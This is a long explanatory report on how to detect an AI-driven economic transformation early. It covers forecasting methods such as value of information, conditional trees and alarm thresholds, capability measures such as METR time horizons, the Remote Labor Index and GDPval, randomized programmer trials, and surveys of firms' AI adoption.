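Several of these signs, such as real interest rates, separate the hypotheses only after some time. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects real rates to rise in a transformation because capital becomes more productive and because people who expect to be much richer will save only if they get a higher return. But companies that borrow heavily for data centres can also push rates up, so the likelihood ratio may be close to 1 in the first years of a boom. It would grow only if rates stayed high after the borrowing slowed.

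The speed of AI research is the sign closest to the centre of the dispute. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and calls this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies, which some observers take as evidence that full automation is on the way. But heavier use alone is weak evidence. According to the joint essay in Asterisk, both camps expect that automating part of AI research will speed up the whole only moderately, because something else will hold it back. By the bottleneck formula, research would go at most twice as fast if AI did half of the work instantly. A better sign would be the pace of research as the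 automated share nears 100 percent, where the two sides' expectations differ.

Letting each camp state its own predictions also helps. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* observes that it is hard to understand one worldview when committed to another. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a forum discussion, Narayanan has said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. This statement is valuable because it names in advance what would count against his own position. It still needs a test of what counts as a working assistant, since one person might accept an assistant that manages a calendar and an inbox, while another might insist on one that can also sort out a disputed phone bill.

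### How much a sign is worth before it appears

The likelihood ratio measures how far a forecast should move if a sign appears. Whether the sign is worth waiting for also depends on how likely it is to appear, and the most dramatic signs are often the least likely. *Value of information* accounts for both the size of the forecast change and the probability of the sign. It is the amount by which learning the answer to one question is expected to reduce uncertainty about a larger one.

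The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p* of a yes, it is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50 percent. If a sign has probability *q* of appearing, then

value of information = H(forecast now) − [*q* × H(forecast if it appears) + (1 − *q*) × H(forecast if it does not)].

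The analyst's 20 percent forecast of a transformation has an entropy of 0.72. She thinks an undramatic sign, such as a modest lead for early adopters by the end of 2028, is 30 percent likely to appear, and seeing it would raise her forecast to 40 percent. Her two possible later forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average 20 percent, or she should already have changed her mind. Her forecast must therefore fall to about 11 percent if the sign doesn't appear. The entropies of the two later forecasts are 0.97 and 0.51, and their weighted average is 0.65. That is 0.07 less than she started with, so she can expect checking for the sign to remove about 10 percent of her uncertainty.

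The same sums for a dramatic sign, and for one that nearly everybody expects, give:

| Kind of sign | Chance it appears | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it does not | Likelihood ratio if it appears | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by nearly everyone | 95% | 20.5% | 10.5% | 1.03 | 0.3% |
| Undramatic | 30% | 40% | 11% | 2.7 | 10% |
| Dramatic | 1% | 90% | 19% | 36 | 2% |

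The dramatic sign would almost settle the matter if it appeared, and would deserve serious attention. But it almost certainly won't appear, and its absence changes the forecast by less than a percentage point, so it is a poor basis for a monitoring programme.

These are averages, so the analyst can still end up less certain than she began. If the undramatic sign appears, her forecast rises from 20 percent to 40 percent, which is closer to an even bet. She has still learned that a transformation is more likely than she thought. The measure also ignores dates and costs. A question that nobody can answer until 2050 may score well but be no help to a government setting its 2028 budget.

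### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use predictions, has applied this measure to AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding questions with a high value of information. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would make some final outcome more or less likely, with a probability for each branch.

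The researchers interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI or existential risk and three of them superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Each interview took about an hour and began with the interviewee's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewee then suggested events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would raise the estimate a lot if they did. They picked the best one, made it more concrete and gave a new estimate on the assumption that it had happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for later dates.

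Staff turned the results into 75 questions precise enough for someone to settle later. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question, then around 20 minutes on each of a shorter list. For comparison, they also rated some of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later dates, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

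The best near-term question was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. Knowing the answer would remove only about 3.6 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The second-best near-term question, about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, would remove 1.7 percent. The best of the popular questions, whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the problem of aligning superintelligence, would remove less than 0.3 percent.

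These results support the method more than any particular question. Eight people is a very small sample, and one person's strong opinion helped the top near-term question. The forecasts were about extinction rather than economic growth, and signs that help predict one may be little use for predicting the other. The popular questions were also fairly easy to beat, since forecasting websites do not choose them for what they reveal about extinction. Most importantly, the ratings record how far forecasters *expect* to change their minds. Until answers start to arrive around 2030, nobody will know whether the near-term questions were good predictors, or even whether the forecasters revised their views as they said they would.

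The study also gives some evidence for letting each camp choose its own questions. The experts were busy, so colleagues who knew their views well chose questions on their behalf to shorten the list before the experts rated it. The experts did not find those choices more informative than the other questions. They gave their second-highest rating to a question about AI making purchases on its own, which the researchers had picked at random from the low-scoring questions.

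A researcher adapting the method to the economy would need a different final question, such as whether US output will grow by more than 10 percent in any year before 2040, and could then interview economists and AI researchers from each camp. McCaslin and colleagues offer a second measure that would suit this purpose, the *value of discrimination*, which is how much the answer to a question is expected to narrow the disagreement between two forecasters. It can be negative if, for example, both sides would read a stock-market crash as confirming what they already thought, because they should then expect to disagree more after one.

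### Watching what other advances depend on

Conditional trees start from what would change a forecaster's mind. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, start from how one advance makes others possible. They call their early warning signs canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask experts which milestones lie on the way to the event of interest.
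2. Have the experts draw a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first allows progress on the second.
3. Watch the milestones from which many arrows lead, and those that block the only route to something important.

They advise asking people about what they know first-hand. A machine learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses every day better than she can predict when AI will match people, and overcoming each of those limits becomes a milestone. For election manipulation, one of their two examples, they would ask managers of online political campaigns what technical obstacles still hold them back.

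Cremer and Whittlestone's other illustration concerns AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental tasks that matter economically. They took their milestones from interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience, and used the resulting map to propose three canaries. The first was the ability to break information into separate, abstract parts that a system can recombine. They thought grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation might all depend on it. The second was flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise old conclusions. The third was the ability to reason about things not directly visible, such as another person's intentions.

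The map is a demonstration and should not carry much weight as evidence. Cremer and Whittlestone drew it alone, and they say the method's value comes from having a group of experts argue over the map. New research could add arrows and change which milestones look important. The three canaries also need a test and a date before they can be used. Without a test, two people could examine the same AI model in 2026 and disagree about whether its memory is flexible.

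The method carries over to the economy. Many of the changes in a transformation, including long chains of tasks that run without a pause and companies with hardly any staff, depend on firms dropping the last human check on AI's work. A regulator could ask insurers every year what share of claims they settle without anyone reviewing the decision. Firms in many trades might also drop the check under the ordinary technology hypothesis, but over decades, so the speed of the change would matter more than the fact that it had started.

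Cremer and Whittlestone point out that a canary is useful only if some time passes between the warning and the event. This may not hold for a rapid transformation. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who came third among forecasters of AI's progress over 2025, expects AI to beat the best human experts at all remote computer work by the early 2030s. She thinks automation of physical work could follow within a year or two. On that schedule, the first milestone would give little warning of the second, and official statistics published a year late would give none.

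### False alarms and missed alarms

A sign also needs a threshold, and raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real transformations. Suppose productivity growth would average 1.5 percent a year without a transformation and 3.5 percent in the early years of one, and that it varies around either average with a standard deviation of one point. An alarm set at 2.5 percent would go off wrongly in 16 percent of ordinary years and miss 16 percent of transformative ones. Raising it to 3.5 percent cuts the false alarms to 2 percent but misses half of the transformative years. A rule that requires two years in a row above 2.5 percent takes a year longer, but if the years are independent, it gives almost as few false alarms, about 2.5 percent, and misses only 29 percent of transformations.

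False alarms multiply when somebody watches many signs at once. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab applies the same cut-offs to all 12 of its indicators. It simulates how each series would have varied if it had kept to its 2010 level with its usual ups and downs. A reading at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, one at or above the 95th as strong evidence, and one at or below the 20th as evidence against. In an unchanged economy, each indicator would therefore have a one in twenty chance of counting as strong evidence. With 12 independent indicators, the chance of at least one such false alarm would be 46 percent. (Real indicators move together, which changes the figure.)

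The choice of baseline matters as much as the cut-off. The lab's baseline holds each series at its 2010 level, so an old upward trend that continues can count as strong evidence. Both indicators it rated strong in July 2026, the capital share and the share of software and research in companies' fixed assets, were such trends. The lab chose this baseline deliberately because it regards the persistence of such trends as evidence. Someone who thinks the trends would have continued without AI would set a higher bar.

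Where to put a threshold depends on what each mistake would cost. If acting needlessly costs *C* and failing to act when necessary costs *L*, acting is worthwhile once the probability of transformation passes

*C* / (*C* + *L*).

The threshold is 10 percent when a missed alarm is nine times as harmful as a false one, and 40 percent when it is one and a half times as harmful.

Cremer and Whittlestone prefer a low threshold, because they would rather spend slightly too much on monitoring than miss a large change. Sarma and colleagues agree that being unprepared could be disastrous, but warn that people can use this reasoning to justify almost any amount of precaution. The harms of overreacting are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear. For instance, rules may favour large companies over startups, or some research may never begin. The two positions are compatible because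 they concern different responses. Extra monitoring costs little, so a weak sign can justify it, but a law that restricts a whole industry needs much better evidence.

### Why an alarm should not decide the response

Sarma and colleagues advise against turning a threshold into a trip wire, which sets off a particular response automatically, even though this would stop officials from explaining away an unwelcome result. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think this is partly because it is hard to specify the right threshold in advance, people dispute its meaning when AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could foresee. Automatic consequences would also give companies a reason to manipulate the measure. Sarma and colleagues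 describe a similar problem with AI tests, which become less informative once developers aim for high scores.

They recommend triggers for reassessment instead. One example is AI that can complete a several-week software project unaided. Another is the automation of more than half of AI research, which should make people reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress. The bottleneck formula suggests that this second trigger would justify little more than a reassessment, since automating half of the work may not even double its speed.

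For jobs, Sarma and colleagues think governments can mostly respond to effects they can observe, such as displaced workers or falling wages. But they add that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up, so governments have to start that work before workers are displaced, rather than wait for a clear sign in the employment figures.

A reassessment is weak because the people doing it can always decide that nothing has changed. A written conditional forecast makes that harder without dictating a policy. The analyst could record in 2026 that she puts the probability of a transformation at 20 percent, and that she will raise it to 40 percent if early adopters are ahead of similar firms by a stated margin at the end of 2028 and lower it to 11 percent if they are not. She may have good reasons to depart from those numbers when the figures arrive, but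 she will have to explain them.

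## Measuring what AI can do in real work

Early adopters of AI can outperform similar firms only if AI can do the work that earns those firms money. Most published scores come from tests that resemble school exams, and they tend to overstate how useful a model will be in a job. Several newer measures are closer to paid work, though each leaves out much of it.

### What exam scores leave out

An exam-style benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told 80,000 Hours that such tests are clean and contained while the real world is messy. For example, a tax question in an exam includes every figure the candidate needs, but an accountant may first have to discover that the client forgot to mention a rental flat.

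Scores also reach a ceiling. On MMLU, a long-standing multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024, and the newsletter Understanding AI points out that differences within such a narrow range could be noise. Researchers then write harder exams, such as Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 13.4 percent when the exam was released in early 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. Because researchers keep replacing exams once scores level off, scores on the current exam are nearly always rising steeply, but this is little help in judging whether the rise matters to an employer.

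Progress on exams is uneven too. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easy to train AI for them, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

Companies also choose when to announce their scores, and usually do so at a product launch. A company could therefore have a much stronger model for months, and use it to build the next one, before anyone outside saw its scores.

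### Task time horizons

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the *time horizon*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes with a given probability. They started with 170 tasks in research and software engineering. A two-hour horizon indicates the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, which it usually finishes much faster than a person.

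METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and checks for cheating. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

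probability of success on a task of length *t* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. Rearranging the curve, as METR (2026) does in a technical note, gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and β is 1. Its 80 percent horizon is then 10 hours, and its 99 percent horizon is 24 minutes. A manager who needs work done right nearly every time should be thinking about something closer to 24 minutes than to 40 hours. (METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.)

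Even at its 50 percent horizon, a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and its title describes AI's research abilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Over 2019–2025 it doubled about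 every 196 days. The horizon grows about tenfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with a little under fourfold at the older one.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few long tasks to narrow the range. METR (2026) had measured human times on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the version of the suite released that January, and had estimated the others.

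*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the recorded times people took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

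A tenfold increase in the time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the figures for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A steady past trend also doesn't settle what comes next. The forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable models of the trend fit METR's earlier data equally well but give very different forecasts.

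Even a perfectly measured time horizon would cover only some kinds of work. The tasks in METR's long-running suite are self-contained, can be marked by a program, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR compares its human completion times with those of a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. METR also found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

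The November update partly tested this. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside AI companies suggest a much shorter horizon on everyday work than METR-style estimates do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with an estimate of the best METR-style horizon on 1 September. That estimate was 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

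The gap is probably real, but these ratios may exaggerate it. Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a different index. Some requests inside a company are also impossible to fulfil, an objection he discusses. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect model could not succeed on more than 80 percent of them, and its 80 percent horizon would be close to zero.

OpenAI's agents look far better under a 50 percent success standard. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's figures, that they complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed on 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), so a single time horizon for "AI research" doesn't show how much their performance varies by task.

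### Paid projects and professional tasks

The *Remote Labor Index* tests AI agents on freelance jobs that clients paid for, rather than on tasks written for a test. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what the original freelancer delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the judges rate the AI's work at least as good.

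The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but the rise is far too large for generous grading to explain.

A client can't tell in advance which 41 percent of projects the AI will complete successfully, so the savings from the successes have to cover the cost of the failures. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, the AI's attempt costs $10, and inspecting its work costs $40. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer. Trying the AI first then saves money only if it succeeds more than 25 percent of the time. The client loses an average of $45 a project at a 2.5 percent success rate, loses $8 at 21 percent, and saves about $33 at 41.3 percent. At these invented prices, trying the AI first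 went from losing money to saving it between two models released in the same year.

The index leaves out projects that require talking with the client or working in a team. It also counts projects rather than dollars, so AI could complete 41 percent of the projects but earn a smaller share of the fees if it did best on the cheap ones.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) covers salaried work in 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compare an AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so on 70.9 percent.

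GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared within weeks of each other, when the best scores were about 48 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Both use work that professionals are paid to do. GDPval's tasks mostly involve documents and come with background material, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require a working game or an animated video and took people far longer. Neither percentage measures the share of all work that AI can do.

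A small employer's own trial can be more informative than either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Epoch's work is not typical, and one organisation's standards are hard to compare with another's. But a hospital trust or an insurer could run the same kind of trial every six months with its own tasks, and would learn more about its own prospects than it could from any general index.

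### Succeeding every time

All the scores so far are averages, but a firm that wants to stop checking AI's work needs to know how consistent that work is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 easy questions, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran 18 models on each question six times. Their strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in all.

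| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Giving models more time to reason helped a lot with symbols and text but much less with pictures.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. On the original questions, not the variants, a person working without tools was right 90.8 percent of the time. Nobody asked people to answer the same questions repeatedly, so the strict score has no human equivalent.

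Small error rates matter because most jobs have many steps. If AI gets each step right 98 percent of the time, errors are independent, and any one error spoils the job, its chance of completing a 50-step job is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent.

| Success per step | Completes 10 steps | Completes 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

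Raising an AI tool's success rate on each step from 98 to 99.9 percent would barely show on a chart of test scores, but a tool that usually failed to complete a job with many steps would then nearly always complete it.

The calculation is too pessimistic in two ways. First, it assumes that errors are independent, and they are not. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try. If its errors fell at random, it would have only a 70 percent chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. It did so 92.4 percent of the time, because it tended to miss the same few questions every time. Second, once a firm has found the steps where the model keeps failing, it can give them to a person.

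AI can also correct itself. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, the error rate per step falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36 percent to about 90 percent. A model's ability to catch its own mistakes may therefore matter more than its initial error rate, and tests that score one answer at a time don't measure that ability.

### Trials with working programmers

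A model can do well on all these measures and still not make anyone more productive, because people have to write instructions, wait, and correct the results. The most direct way to measure the effect on productivity is a randomised trial, in which people or tasks are randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The tasks done without AI serve as the counterfactual.

METR ran the best-known randomized trial of AI tools in real work in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in large, mature software projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided, task by task, whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took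 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

The slowdown applies only to a few experts working in code they knew thoroughly, with tools that are now nearly two years old. Less experienced people working in unfamiliar code have more to gain. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is probably the more lasting finding. If programmers can mistake a 19 percent slowdown for a 20 percent speedup, surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them are weak evidence.

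METR began a larger trial later in 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial were now about 18 percent faster with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower), and new recruits were about 4 percent faster (from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower). Both intervals included zero.

METR considered these figures unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Holding back tasks can make the measured time saving too small. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 percent, but if she holds back three of the tasks on which AI helps,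 the measured saving is 14 percent. METR also had trouble measuring the hours of people running several AI agents at once, and it had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.

The true gain in late 2025 was therefore probably larger than the trial found, though nobody can say by how much. Trials of this design will get harder to run. A company could avoid some of the difficulty by releasing a new tool to randomly chosen teams a few months before other teams, since nobody would have to give up a tool they already had. Cotra has urged AI companies to run trials on their own internal products.

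### What AI is allowed to do unsupervised

The share of a company's code that AI writes, which AI executives often cite, is a poor measure of productivity. Lines of code are easy to produce, some of the AI's lines replace ones a person would have typed in seconds, and someone may still have to read them all.

Cotra proposes a different measure, the share of changes to a company's code that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Two companies could both report that AI writes 90 percent of their code and still score very differently. If an engineer at the first company reads each change before accepting it, that company scores zero. If another AI approves two out of three changes at the second, that company scores about 60 percent, and people there have largely stopped being the limit on how fast the software changes.

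Her measure would need safeguards. A company could raise the figure by splitting work into trivial changes, or by being careless. Counting only changes above a certain size would help, as would publishing the share that engineers later had to reverse. If unsupervised changes rose while reversals stayed flat, that would be good evidence that AI had become reliable enough to work alone.

Cotra would also track how much higher-level authority companies hand to AI in practice. She gives no formula, but an auditor could ask how much computing time an AI may use without a person's approval, or whether it can cancel an experiment that a person started. By OpenAI's account, this indicator was still low in September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.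 People still set the priorities, chose which results to pursue, and decided whether to release a system. OpenAI also said that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that research as a whole probably would not speed up as much, because it has other bottlenecks.

To stop companies from choosing when to report results, Cotra suggests that they publish their highest internal test scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, whether or not they have a product to launch. Outsiders could then see whether the gap is widening between the models a company uses internally and the ones it sells.

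### Secrets and redactions

Companies have reason to keep such figures private, since the figures could help competitors. Each company could instead report to a third party that publishes only an industry average. Cotra doubts that this would hide much, because there are so few companies. If three companies average 40 percent on some measure and one has already announced its figure of 20 percent, a rival at 30 percent can work out that the third is at 70 percent.

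A government agency could instead collect the data in confidence, as central banks do with the banks they supervise. Cotra sees the appeal but would prefer the data to be public. The right indicators are still changing, and she thinks a small agency short of technical staff would struggle to interpret them quickly or to convince anyone when it raised an alarm. She compares confidential reporting to a pandemic in which only governments could see the infection data.

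In a trial of a third arrangement, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

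Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. But METR had kept the right to disclose such redactions, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which a company's own announcement usually doesn't tell them. They still cannot check the estimate, and METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

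The visit also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement was not false, but a factor of two was close to the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's own safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the company had already crossed that threshold after she read METR's public version. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, so she had to guess at the most important evidence.

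## Measuring adoption, spending and prices

Estimates of the share of companies using AI in 2026 range from a quarter to nearly nine-tenths. These figures measure how many firms use AI at all, but a transformation would require deep adoption, in which AI does a large part of the work.

### Counting users

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 firms every two weeks. The consultant Kent Applied lists the national results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. McKinsey surveys people in 97 countries about their employers, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. Ramp, which provides US companies with payment cards and expense software, can see which customers pay for AI. Its lead economist gives the October results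 in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

Other surveys ask workers about their use of AI. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* covers generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Gallup asks employees how often they use AI, and *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a recent result.

| Source | Population | What counts as use | Share |
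|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms with employees | Any business function, last two weeks | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |
| Ramp | Its US business customers | Paid for AI during the month | 56.8% (October 2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Active use of AI | 69% (published early 2026) |
| McKinsey | Respondents' organisations, 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% (May–June 2026) |
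| Harvard University | US workers aged 18–64 | Generative AI for work | 40.5% (August 2026) |
| Gallup | US employees | At least weekly | 28% (reported October 2026) |

### Why the counts differ

Rewording a survey question can change measured AI adoption as much as a year of real growth does. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the share of firms saying yes jumped from 10 to 17 percent, according to Goldschlag in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. The share rose about seven more points over the next eleven months.

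In October 2026, the bureau changed the question again to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The national figure was 24.6 percent in the last survey before the change, and 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the first two after it. The new name seems to have made little difference, although the bureau also introduced more familiar examples, such as marketing and coding, which could have led some extra firms to report using it.

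Larger firms use AI more, so the measured adoption rate also depends on whether researchers count firms or workers. If one firm with 1,000 staff uses AI and nine firms with ten staff each do not, 10 percent of firms use it, but 92 percent of workers are at a firm that does. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports Census research from around the start of 2026 that put use at 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of workers said in a separate survey, at about the same time, that they used generative AI for work. The surveys are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that many people use AI at firms that do not report using it.

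Measured adoption also depends on the time window and the definition of AI. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026, half used AI at some point in the year, but 28 percent used it daily or weekly (Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*). Goldschlag notes that 78 percent of the US firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used some AI-related technology, a category that includes robots and self-driving vehicles, while 54 percent used language models to produce text.

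Some samples are also far from typical. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp's customers are not representative of US businesses, and its data leave out free tools and anything a firm pays for outside Ramp.

The Census survey is the best guide to how widely US firms use AI, because it samples all kinds of employers and collects responses every two weeks. It shows that AI use is not yet universal. Willison averaged six surveys up to early October and found that use ranged from 21.1 percent of firms with five to nine employees to 40.7 percent of those with 250 or more. If the national figure keeps rising at the past year's pace, it will reach only about 35 percent by the end of 2027.

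### Measuring depth

The share of working hours in which people use AI is more informative than the share of people who have used it. In the Harvard tracker's August 2026 survey, workers used generative AI for 5.3 percent of all working hours and thought it saved them 2.1 percent, or about 24 minutes for each hour of use. They may have overestimated the savings, since the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

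FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* uses the same survey to show that the share of work hours spent using AI rose from 4.1 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The share of hours saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent over the same period. Even if workers had turned every saved hour into extra output, the increase in time saved would have added only about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

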